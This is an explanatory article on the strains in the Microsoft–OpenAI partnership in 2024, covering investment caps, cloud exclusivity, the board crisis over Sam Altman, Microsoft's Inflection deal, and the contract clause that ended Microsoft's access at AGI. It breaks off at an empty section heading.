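# The strains in the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership in 2024 and the renegotiation that followed

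## What Microsoft and OpenAI owed each other before 2024

Microsoft has been the largest investor in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since 2019, and for years it was also OpenAI's only supplier of computing power. By October 2024 the partnership was under strain, according to *Microsoft-OpenAI ties shows signs of fraying due to concerns over stability* (Metz, Isaac and Griffith, 2024), a New York Times report that cited 19 people familiar with the relationship. The companies disagreed about money, computing power and a contract clause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Training and running a leading AI model takes billions of dollars and very large numbers of specialized chips, so a company that supplies both, and also holds rights to the models, can influence what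 the developer builds and whom it sells to.

Many of the documents behind this history come from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning their nonprofit mission and Microsoft of helping them. GeekWire, a Seattle technology site, cautioned that the exhibits are a partial record that favors Musk's claims. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict left the merits of the case undecided. Musk said on X that he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

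### The terms of the partnership

The bargain covered capital, compute (the computing power, mostly from specialized chips in data centers, needed to train and run AI models), a license to OpenAI's technology, and rights to approve OpenAI's largest corporate decisions.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders came to believe that AGI would cost more than donors would give, and in March 2019 they announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose structure they called "capped profit". Investors and employees could earn a return up to a ceiling that each negotiated in advance. Anything above the ceiling would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company. OpenAI set the ceiling for first-round investors at 100 times their investment and expected lower multiples in later rounds (OpenAI, 2019).

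Microsoft invested four months later, and twice more before 2024. The judge in the Musk case, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, listed the sums among the undisputed facts in a ruling of January 2026, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*:

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Most that Microsoft could take out | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
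| March 2021 | up to $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from January 2025 | 6 |

Microsoft's multiples were far below 100, but OpenAI LP's overall cap still stood above $250 billion, and the nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after the company had reached it. In a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among the exhibits, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she did not think it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She added that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make its real money from Azure, its cloud computing business, which would have OpenAI as a customer.

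Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models, and OpenAI would buy its cloud computing only from Microsoft. In their public announcements, OpenAI (2019) named Microsoft its "exclusive cloud provider", and Microsoft (2019) added that OpenAI would move its existing services to Azure. In January 2023, Microsoft (2023) said the exclusivity covered every OpenAI workload, including research, consumer products and the API, which outside developers use to access OpenAI's models.

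Microsoft and OpenAI had obligations to each other, and the most detailed official account of them is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the British merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). Under the 2023 agreement, which runs for about eight years, Microsoft had to deliver a series of supercomputers and OpenAI had to buy them. Cash that Microsoft put into OpenAI could therefore return to Microsoft as payment for Azure. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) called this pattern "circular spending" in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) and suggested that cloud companies may use it to reduce their potential losses on such investments. They were describing three partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, and warned that not every term applied to all of them.

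In return for its capital, Microsoft also received a license to use OpenAI's models and other intellectual property. The license was narrow at first. According to the ruling on FindLaw, the 2019 agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive license to commercialize one OpenAI model for one year, during which OpenAI could not release that model as open source. OpenAI said it was licensing its technology because it needed money for compute and did not want to become a product company. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, wrote in the July 2019 announcement that building a product "would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead.

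Both halves of that plan had changed by 2023. The companies widened the license in 2021 and again in 2023, until it covered OpenAI's IP generally, with exceptions that included AGI (a later section explains the clause under which Microsoft would lose access). The license was exclusive in that no third company could have the same rights, though OpenAI kept them for itself. OpenAI had also become a product company. At first only Microsoft could commercialize the partnership's work, but the 2021 agreement let OpenAI do so as well, and the two were soon selling to the same customers. Microsoft told the CMA that ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI announced in August 2023, directly targeted Microsoft's existing business clients.

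Under a revenue-sharing agreement, each company paid the other a percentage of what it earned from OpenAI's IP. Microsoft's portion was reportedly about 20%, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

The approval rights are the least obvious part of the bargain, because on paper Microsoft had almost no role in running OpenAI and held no board seat. The CMA found that Microsoft could have appointed a director to the nonprofit's board under the 2019 and 2021 agreements but never did, and that the 2023 agreement dropped the right. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft corporate development executive, testified in the Musk case that the company had "zero voting rights."

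Microsoft's power came instead from its position as an investor in the subsidiary. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner (here the nonprofit) manages the business and limited partners put in money. An internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 lists "Major Decisions" that the general partner could not take alone, including changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. As GeekWire explained from the exhibits, these decisions needed the approval of a majority of the limited partners, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so the others could not form a majority without it, which gave it a veto. The veto did not let Microsoft force OpenAI to do anything, but OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganize, and that consent became decisive in 2025.

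The CMA used the same distinction between blocking and directing to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In British merger law a company has "material influence" if it can sway another's policy, for instance through a veto, and "de facto control" only if it can determine that policy. The regulator concluded in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, and that this influence was high but fell short of control. Some of its examples date from 2023. Microsoft's hold on compute had hampered OpenAI's work with firms that used other clouds. OpenAI had also approached Microsoft about collaborating with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The regulator redacted much of the detail, so it is hard to tell how far Microsoft caused that outcome.

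### Early worries about dependence

Microsoft's executives worried about the arrangement well before the disputes of 2024. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a deposition that Bill Gates had wanted the company to build its own AI rather than bet on OpenAI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, disagreed because he thought Microsoft was badly behind. In June 2019 he wrote to Nadella and Gates that he had become "very, very worried" after studying the gap between Google and Microsoft in training models. Nadella sided with Scott. Microsoft thus invested partly to make up for its own weakness in AI, but relying on OpenAI risked making that weakness permanent.

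In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to invest another $10 billion, Nadella wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computer around an operating system from Microsoft, then a small supplier, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. Musk's lawyer produced the email when Nadella testified on May 11, 2026, according to GeekWire, which followed the court's audio stream. Nadella told the court that Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, and so had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. The IP license was part of his answer, as he wanted to be sure that Microsoft could use what OpenAI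 invented and would keep building its own knowledge in the meantime.

OpenAI depended on Microsoft at least as much. Mira Murati, then one of its vice presidents, wrote in notes from 2022 that the goal people inside the company cited most was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted to see that figure before justifying the next investment. OpenAI also ran short of capacity. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Altman texted Nadella that the service had hit its limit of 6 million daily users and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up.

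A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board from Brad Smith, the company's president, showed a return of $92 billion on a cumulative investment of $13 billion. The $92 billion is the sum of the three caps in the table above (20 + 12 + 60), so it is better read as the most Microsoft could then receive than as a forecast, although Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called it a target and GeekWire called it a projection. A footnote gave the 20% annual increase in the caps from 2025, which would double them in about four years. Nadella confirmed the figures in court and said the return could just as easily have been zero.

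### Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

The limits of Microsoft's rights became clear on Friday, November 17, 2023, when the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive without consulting Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Murati, by then chief technology officer and the board's choice as interim chief executive, called Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. He got the news at noon, as the public announcement was published. None of the Major Decisions that GeekWire listed concerned the choice of chief executive, and Microsoft had no director on the board.

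Microsoft did have money, computing power and a license, which together made it a plausible new home for OpenAI's staff. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), with papers ready to file when the state registry opened on Monday. Nadella later confirmed that Microsoft had estimated the cost of absorbing the OpenAI team at roughly $25 billion, enough to match the employees' pay and the OpenAI equity they had not yet received. On Sunday night he announced that Microsoft would hire Altman. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to follow unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring them was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been for them to go to competitors.

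Microsoft's executives also had a say in who would replace the old directors. On November 21 Altman, who was negotiating his return, texted Nadella, Scott and Smith about candidates. The texts were first released as a court exhibit with the names redacted, and GeekWire published most of the names after Nadella testified. Scott replied "strong strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud. Nadella also objected to Greene, and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He acknowledged in court that he did so because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

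Musk's lawyers presented the thread as proof that Microsoft steered a nonprofit board on which it had no formal role. Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had started these discussions and asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored his views. The appointment of Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary, gives Nadella's account some support, because Summers became a director even though Smith had called him "too risky." But nobody Microsoft flatly rejected joined the new board, and it is hard to believe that Altman would have pressed for someone his main backer had ruled out.

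The CMA, which reviewed internal documents from both companies, took a view between the two positions. It found that the directors had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, that Microsoft afterwards dealt mainly with Altman and OpenAI's executives, and that Microsoft's role in choosing the new board was "not decisive". It also thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support.

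In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the nonprofit's board, its first formal place there since the 2023 agreement. Altman had asked Nadella that autumn for billions of dollars more, and Nadella was initially willing. Metz and colleagues reported that Microsoft reconsidered after Altman's dismissal.

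## Money, computing power and Microsoft's search for alternatives in 2024

Metz and colleagues' article reports that in the months after Altman's dismissal, OpenAI kept asking Microsoft for more money and computing power, and Microsoft would not agree. OpenAI also tried to renegotiate the partnership to get more computing power at lower cost, while Microsoft's executives worried that their AI work depended too heavily on OpenAI. The article remains the main public account of this period, and nearly all its sources were anonymous. Although 19 people described the relationship, none of the claims below rests on more than six of them. Some of these claims come from longer extracts of the article in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?* and Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI*.

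| Claim | Basis given | Quoted in |
|---|---|---|
| Nadella reconsidered new investment after the dismissal | four people familiar with the talks | Metz and colleagues |
| Nadella said privately that the dismissal had shocked and concerned him | five people | Metz and colleagues |
| Microsoft let OpenAI depart from cloud exclusivity in June 2024 | six people | Slashdot |
| The Oracle deal that followed was worth about $10 billion | two people | Slashdot |
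| OpenAI's compute costs would reach $37.5 billion a year by 2029 | documents the newspaper reviewed | Slashdot |
| Microsoft agreed to charge less for compute under a future contract | one person | Thurrott |
| OpenAI employees complained of too little compute | three people | Slashdot |
| Some said Microsoft would be to blame if a rival reached AGI first | two people | Slashdot |
| Suleyman led Microsoft's work on replacing OpenAI's services | two people | Metz and colleagues |
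| Suleyman yelled at an OpenAI employee, and Microsoft engineers ignored download protocols | two people | Thurrott |

The evidence is strongest for the forecasts and the Oracle exception. It is weaker for the stories about individual behavior, which include complaints only from OpenAI's side.

Altman said in a statement that OpenAI was "deeply grateful" for the partnership and that Microsoft's early bet and computing power had been essential to its research. Kevin Scott came closer to a rebuttal, saying that Microsoft had "continued to invest in OpenAI at many discrete points". GeekWire reported that Microsoft itself did not comment on the article.

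OpenAI's statements to the CMA, the British merger regulator, provide some independent evidence that the relationship was souring. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft could neither control nor materially influence it. On September 23, 2024, less than four weeks before the article appeared, it told the regulator that Microsoft had potential levers over five "critical inputs" and gave examples of their use. The CMA redacted the list. OpenAI was bargaining with Microsoft at the time and had reason to stress its partner's power, but a company on easy terms with its largest investor would be unlikely to have made that submission.

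### The request for more money

OpenAI needed outside capital because its computing bill alone was larger than its income. Its revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion, by the CMA's figures, and it expected to spend at least $5.4 billion on compute. It expected to lose $5 billion that year. In a talk at Stanford University that spring, Altman said he did not care whether the company burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills on the way to AGI (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Are Microsoft and OpenAI becoming full-on frenemies?*).

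Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by 2024. During the November 2023 crisis at OpenAI, Nadella said on a podcast that Microsoft was "never going to get back into a situation where we get surprised". Investing more on the same terms would have increased Microsoft's exposure to a board that had already surprised it once.

Still, Microsoft did not stop paying altogether. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm that put in more than $1 billion, and Microsoft took part. The CMA called Microsoft's share "a further substantial sum" and redacted the figure. A rough estimate is possible from Lee (2025), in *OpenAI and Microsoft Are Avoiding a Messy Breakup*, who put Microsoft's total investment at $13.75 billion. If the earlier total was exactly $13 billion, about $750 million went in that October, or 11% of the round. (Lee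 dated the whole investment to 2019, so the figure needs some caution.)

That would be a small sum beside the $10 billion Microsoft committed in January 2023. Much of that commitment was cloud computing rather than cash, according to Goldman, so OpenAI may still have been drawing on it in 2024. Scott's statement and the anonymous accounts can therefore both be true. Microsoft refused the billions that Altman asked for in the autumn of 2023, and a year later it joined a round that other investors led.

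OpenAI had sought those investors while Microsoft held back. Two people told the New York Times that it wanted backers who could help it in other ways, including Apple, the chipmaker Nvidia and MGX, an investment firm controlled by the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia and MGX invested, but Apple did not. The round valued OpenAI at $157 billion, which strengthened its bargaining position with Microsoft, as DeepLearning.AI's *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* pointed out. OpenAI also obtained a credit line from a group of banks, which the CMA put at $4.4 billion. By holding back, Microsoft had limited its risk but given up some of its influence, and the CMA concluded that the new funding had made OpenAI less financially dependent on it.

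### Why one supplier was no longer enough

Forecasts in OpenAI's documents imply that its annual compute costs would grow about sevenfold in five years, from $5.4 billion in 2024 to $37.5 billion in 2029. At a steady growth rate, the costs would rise about 47% a year and total about $100 billion from 2025 through 2029, more than seven times what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

Under cloud exclusivity, Microsoft would have had to supply nearly all of this, paying up front for data centers and chips to serve a single customer that was losing billions of dollars a year. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, worried that meeting all of OpenAI's demands could hurt Microsoft if the servers did not turn a profit, according to Windows Central's *There are people inside both companies that hate this thing*. OpenAI worried that Microsoft would build too little, since OpenAI could not buy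 the rest elsewhere without permission. It also could not use a rival's offer to bargain down the price. The CMA found that Microsoft's hold on compute allowed it to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI.

In June 2024, Microsoft relieved some of that pressure by agreeing to a contract exception that allowed OpenAI to sign a deal with Oracle, a software and cloud company that competes with Azure. Oracle supplied computers filled with AI chips, and Microsoft supplied the software that ran them. Microsoft thus avoided the cost of the hardware while remaining an intermediary between OpenAI and the computers it used.

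Thurrott took the deal to mean that Microsoft was no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud partner. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2024), the annual report it filed with the US securities regulator a few weeks later, still called Microsoft the exclusive provider and stated that Azure "powers all of OpenAI's workloads". Either description is defensible, depending on whether Microsoft's software running on Oracle's computers counts as Azure. Microsoft reportedly agreed to a price cut that autumn, which addressed OpenAI's other complaint, the cost of computing power, although the exact terms were unclear.

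Dissatisfied OpenAI employees complained that Microsoft would be to blame if a rival reached AGI first. Their complaint assumes that Microsoft withheld spare capacity, but the evidence points more toward a general shortage. Microsoft's own AI teams had also gone short, as GeekWire reported from Nadella's testimony, and Lee judged that OpenAI needed more than Microsoft could build. The cause may not have mattered much to the employees, since exclusivity meant that any shortage at Microsoft also affected OpenAI. Microsoft also had mixed incentives, because the AGI clause would take effect if OpenAI reached AGI first.

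### The Inflection deal

Microsoft also looked for sources of AI besides OpenAI, which was itself seeking other suppliers and investors. Microsoft's largest step was a deal in March 2024 with Inflection AI, a two-year-old start-up whose founders included Mustafa Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. Inflection trained its own models and ran a free chatbot, Pi, which it promoted for its emotional intelligence. Microsoft had already invested in Inflection and given it a line of credit.

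Microsoft signed a set of agreements, listed in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), instead of buying Inflection. It hired almost all of Inflection's team. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, a new division for consumer products such as the Copilot chatbot, and another Inflection founder, Karén Simonyan, became its chief scientist. Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property and, separately, for a waiver of any legal claims by Inflection and its shareholders over the hiring. It also enlarged the credit line, removed restrictions on how Inflection could use the money, and agreed to lend back some of the engineers for a transition period. Inflection remained a separate company, with a new chief executive and a plan to sell AI to businesses.

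Metz and colleagues wrote that Microsoft paid at least $650 million to hire the staff, while Goldman wrote that it paid $650 million for the intellectual property. The CMA's list suggests that both accounts simplify a package of several payments, but the regulator redacted the amounts.

Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for the rest of the company, because it already had Copilot and did not want a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark. The regulator found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent" but also showed other motives, which the regulator redacted.

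Microsoft had not bought Inflection itself, so the CMA first had to decide whether the deal was a merger. It opened its inquiry on July 16, 2024 and decided on September 4 that the deal was a "relevant merger situation", meaning a transaction it has the power to review. Under British law, an "enterprise" is all or part of the activities of a business and need not be a legal entity. The CMA reasoned that models and chatbots go out of date quickly without further development, so the people who develop them are the core of the business. By hiring the team and licensing its work, Microsoft had acquired the ability to continue Inflection's activities. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how may be enough even without other assets.

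The transaction also had to meet a size test, which it did because Microsoft and Inflection together had more than 25% of chatbot web visits in Britain. The CMA reached that figure by counting ChatGPT among Microsoft's products, because Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. It then cleared the deal because Pi added at most five percentage points to the combined share, had failed to keep new users, and had distinctive features that competitors could easily copy. The decision meant that British merger law could apply to hiring deals of this kind, but it placed no restriction on Microsoft.

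### Building on OpenAI and preparing to replace it

According to Metz and colleagues, Suleyman's division at Microsoft built consumer products on OpenAI's software, and he was also in charge of developing technology to replace OpenAI's services. The latter claim comes from two anonymous sources, but it fits a report in The Information, a technology publication, which Goldman summarized in May 2024. According to that report, Microsoft was preparing a very large model called MAI-1, under Suleyman's supervision, to compete with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Altman was among those at OpenAI who were angry that Suleyman had joined Microsoft.

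Microsoft had also developed Phi, a family of small language models that cost less to run than the largest models. It used Meta's Llama in some products and offered Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, to Azure customers, according to a Microsoft statement in TechTalks' *The growing rift between Microsoft and OpenAI* (2025). In the same statement, Microsoft promised to continue to "partner very very deeply with OpenAI". Phi, Llama and Mixtral could replace OpenAI's models for cheaper and simpler tasks, but they were no substitute for its best ones.

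In July 2024, Microsoft took two formal steps that looked like further signs of distance from OpenAI. It gave up its right to send an observer to the nonprofit's board, about seven months after gaining it. At the end of the month, it named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report for the first time, according to the Wall Street Journal's *Microsoft Adds OpenAI to Its List of Competitors in AI and Search*. The annual report listed OpenAI as a rival in AI and in search and news advertising. NBC New York noted that OpenAI had announced a prototype search engine the week before.

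Neither step is strong evidence of a rift. Regulators were then examining whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and Entrepreneur linked Microsoft's decision to give up its board observer seat to that scrutiny. In the same month, Microsoft argued to the CMA that OpenAI's new partnership with Apple showed OpenAI was independent. Keeping an observer on the board would have weakened that argument, and calling OpenAI a competitor supported it. The two companies were also competing, and a listed company has to describe its competition to shareholders.

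In October 2024 GeekWire asked Microsoft whether it was effectively outsourcing long-term AI research to OpenAI. Microsoft said no and pointed to its own research, an answer that is hard to reconcile with Nadella's later testimony that the company had been outsourcing much of its core development. The two companies were now also competing for staff. In the week of the New York Times article, Sébastien Bubeck, one of Microsoft's leading AI researchers, left for OpenAI, which had opened an office near Microsoft's headquarters.

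### Which acts broke the contract

OpenAI employees complained that Suleyman had yelled at one of their colleagues on a video call because he thought OpenAI was delivering new technology to Microsoft too slowly. Others objected that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed protocols. Having some Microsoft engineers in OpenAI's San Francisco offices also caused friction, according to Thurrott.

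These are the only acts of 2024 that come close to a breach of contract. The 2023 agreement required OpenAI to disclose certain things to Microsoft and to collaborate with it on building new models into Microsoft's products. If OpenAI was slow to hand over technology it owed, Suleyman had a valid complaint under the contract, however he expressed it. But the CMA redacted what OpenAI had to disclose, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was late. Microsoft was probably entitled to the downloaded software, since its license covered most of OpenAI's intellectual property, and the complaint was about how the engineers obtained it. Whether that broke the contract depends on whether the protocols were legally binding, and neither company has published them.

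OpenAI would have breached its agreement if it had signed the Oracle deal without Microsoft's consent, but it asked for consent and got it. Microsoft didn't need permission for most of its own hedging. The published terms didn't require Microsoft to make new investments after 2023, keep its observer seat on OpenAI's board or use only OpenAI's models, and they didn't stop it from hiring a competitor's staff.

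The deal with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025). The cap limited the computing power used for training. The ban was to last until 2030, when the 2023 agreement was due to expire, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which cites The Information. Neither the exact threshold nor the computing power planned for MAI-1 is public, so it is impossible to tell how close that project came to the limit. The cap made the Inflection deal a weaker hedge than its price suggests, because Microsoft had hired a team that knew how to train large models but could not let it exceed the size OpenAI's contract allowed.

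## The clause that would end Microsoft's access at AGI

The AGI clause made the limits on Microsoft's own research matter more. Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's new technology once OpenAI reached AGI, and could then have been without OpenAI's best system or permission to build its own. The 2019 contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk v. Altman, but neither company has published the terms they added in 2023. Accounts of those terms come from the New York Times, The Information and WIRED, whose reporters relied on anonymous sources and some documents OpenAI had distributed to investors.

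### From the 2019 announcement to the contract

When OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment on July 22, 2019, it offered to license only "pre-AGI technologies". It described AGI as a system that could master a field of study to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one human, and compared this to a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The announcement did not specify who would decide that AGI had arrived or what would happen to the license then.

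The 36-page contract defines AGI differently, as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. A system that did ordinary office work better than people do could meet this definition without any of Curie's talent. A brilliant scientific assistant would fail it if it needed constant supervision, because it would not be autonomous. OpenAI's charter uses almost the same wording, but with the plural "systems." That might matter in a lawsuit, because a collection of specialized programs would fit the charter's wording more easily than the contract's.

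The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had "attained AGI" (Goldman, Fortune, 2024). Microsoft's commercial rights would not cover such a system, because the terms "only apply to pre-AGI technology", according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI reaches new agreement with Microsoft to change its corporate structure*.

The definition gives a board or a judge little to measure. The 2026 Reuters column *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* asked whether anyone could establish that a system outperforms people before companies had used it, or while legal and ethical concerns were slowing its use. The economic value of many jobs is also hard to define. Other industries have learned to avoid such triggers. Catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes, once had vague terms. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years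 over what their contract covered. Newer bonds use measurements such as the wind speed at a named location. Buyers of experimental drugs similarly tie later payments to events like regulatory approval by a certain date.

### The terms reported for 2023

WIRED published two accounts of the clause in 2025. Kylie Robison wrote *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations*, which eDiscovery Today's *Definition of Artificial General Intelligence Key to OpenAI & Microsoft Rift* (2025) summarized, and Steven Levy wrote *Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI Fight Is Bigger Than a Contract*. Together they describe three parts:

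- **AGI under the charter.** OpenAI's board could find that the company had reached AGI as the charter defines it. Microsoft had no vote on this and could contest the finding only in court.
- **Sufficient AGI.** OpenAI also had to show evidence that its technology would generate the profits owed to investors, about $100 billion. Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met this test, but could not withhold its agreement unreasonably.
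- **A limit on Microsoft.** The contract restricted Microsoft's own pursuit of AGI.

In Levy's account, the limit covered all of Microsoft's work on AGI. In Robison's, it covered only work that used OpenAI's intellectual property, which would have left the former Inflection team free to pursue AGI with its own methods. Levy's account fits later events better. Windows Central reported that the companies' new agreement, signed in October 2025, allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI independently or with other companies. Microsoft would hardly have needed that permission if the old limit had applied only to OpenAI's technology.

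The Information made the $100 billion figure public in December 2024. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted the key passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could earn the "maximum total profits" owed to its first investors, including Microsoft.

Some summaries left out parts of this. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* assumed that the figure meant annual profits, but the quoted passage refers to a total. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* suggested that the threshold could be many years away because OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029. That would be true if the test were based on actual earnings, but OpenAI did not have to earn the money first. It could present evidence of future profits while still making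 losses, although the losses would make that evidence easier to dispute.

The $100 billion threshold also seems to follow from OpenAI's capped-profit structure. Microsoft's caps came to $92 billion, so most of the $100 billion would have gone to Microsoft. If the threshold depended on what investors were owed, it would have risen over time, because Microsoft's $60 billion cap from 2023 was to grow by 20% a year from 2025. That cap alone would reach about $149 billion after five increases. If the contract fixed the threshold at $100 billion, it would have become easier to meet as OpenAI grew.

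Reports also disagree on whether OpenAI needed both findings to cut Microsoft off. The Information's phrase "only when" implies that a declaration without the profit evidence would not be enough, and The Decoder also described the profit requirement as an addition to the capability-based definition. In Robison's account, the board's finding under the charter is sufficient by itself. The Information had seen documents that OpenAI gave its investors, so its version probably deserves more weight, though a summary for investors can leave out exceptions.

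### How the terms would work in practice

Three invented cases show what would depend on these details.

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most office and technical work better than people, but cheap competitors have driven prices down and OpenAI has no evidence of large profits. The board, which alone decides whether the system meets the charter's definition, declares AGI. Microsoft can challenge that decision only by suing. If the contract also requires OpenAI to show sufficient AGI, Microsoft keeps its license to everything, including the new system, until OpenAI can do so. If the board's declaration is enough, Microsoft keeps its license only to the earlier models.

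Suppose OpenAI builds a system that only designs medicines, and signed orders show it will earn $150 billion. Designing medicines is a small part of the economy's valuable work, so the system is not AGI under the charter, and the board could not honestly declare that it is. Microsoft would keep access to this system and all the others. After The Information's report, a simplified version of the clause spread in which profits alone define AGI, for instance in the Slashdot headline *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. Under that version, Microsoft would lose access to the system even though it is not generally intelligent.

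In the last case, a system outperforms people at most work and OpenAI has strong evidence that it will earn more than $100 billion, but Microsoft objects. The board decides the charter question, and its finding stands unless a court overturns it. Microsoft can reject the profit evidence only if its refusal is reasonable, and a judge would probably have to decide whether it is. If OpenAI won, Microsoft would keep the older models and lose the new one. It is unclear from the press accounts who could use the new system during the lawsuit. The agreement was due to expire in 2030, so a dispute as long as the one over the hurricane bonds could have lasted nearly until then.

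The older models would still be useful to Microsoft at first because, as Futurism noted, it used OpenAI's technology to build products such as Copilot. But they would lose value each year, since Microsoft would have no right to their successors and, as the CMA had noted in the Inflection case, models go out of date quickly.

One source gave The Information a different account, in which Microsoft would receive any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. The clause would then have mattered mainly after 2030. This is hard to reconcile with press reports in 2025, including one excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI, Microsoft Rift Hinges on How Smart AI Can Get*, that OpenAI could limit access as soon as its systems reached AGI. Microsoft was by then fighting to change the clause, and it would have had less reason to do so if its access until 2030 was already safe.

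### The objection to a profit test

Thurrott called the profit definition "patently ludicrous". He argued that AGI is a technical term and that people can prove or disprove that a system has reached it by using the system. Profit depends on prices, competition, regulation and the cost of computing power as well as on what a system can do. A company could build AGI and earn little from it if a competitor released something similar a month later.

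The test is therefore a poor definition of intelligence, but it also served to make an early declaration of AGI harder. Otherwise, OpenAI's board could have used a disputed definition to end Microsoft's access to new models, and Microsoft would have had to persuade a court that the board was wrong. The test meant that OpenAI also needed figures that Microsoft's accountants could examine. This argument holds only if the contract required both the board's finding that AGI had been reached and a finding that the financial test had been met.

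The test still fell short of the measurable triggers that Reuters recommended. Unlike a wind speed, which can be measured, the ability to earn $100 billion has to be forecast, and two companies with opposite interests can produce very different forecasts from the same sales figures.

### Why each company signed

OpenAI could pay for its research by licensing only its pre-AGI systems and still tell donors and staff that the nonprofit would keep control of AGI.

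Microsoft stood to benefit long before AGI arrived, if it ever did. Some of its leading researchers had been unimpressed by OpenAI's larger ambitions. In emails from early 2018 that GeekWire found among the court exhibits, Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, wrote that on a visit to OpenAI he "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Eric Horvitz, another senior scientist, had suggested to Brockman that they work on using AI to extend human intellect instead of beating humans, and sensed little interest. A year later Microsoft's executives were worried about Google and wanted OpenAI as a customer for Azure. Giving up rights to a system they did not expect soon was, as Reuters put it, "probably an easy concession".

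The clause was a bigger concession by January 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for less than two months and Microsoft was committing $10 billion. The reports do not establish which company proposed the sufficient-AGI test, but Microsoft had more to gain from it because the test gave Microsoft a say in a decision that had belonged to OpenAI's board alone.

The test also suited the capped-profit structure. In a 2023 passage that Willison quoted, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI creating a benign superintelligence, paying its investors their capped return, and then leaving them to go back to working for humanity. The investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to it. Microsoft's real position was slightly worse, because it could lose access once OpenAI had shown that it was able to earn the money, possibly years before Microsoft received any of it.

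### A safeguard that became leverage

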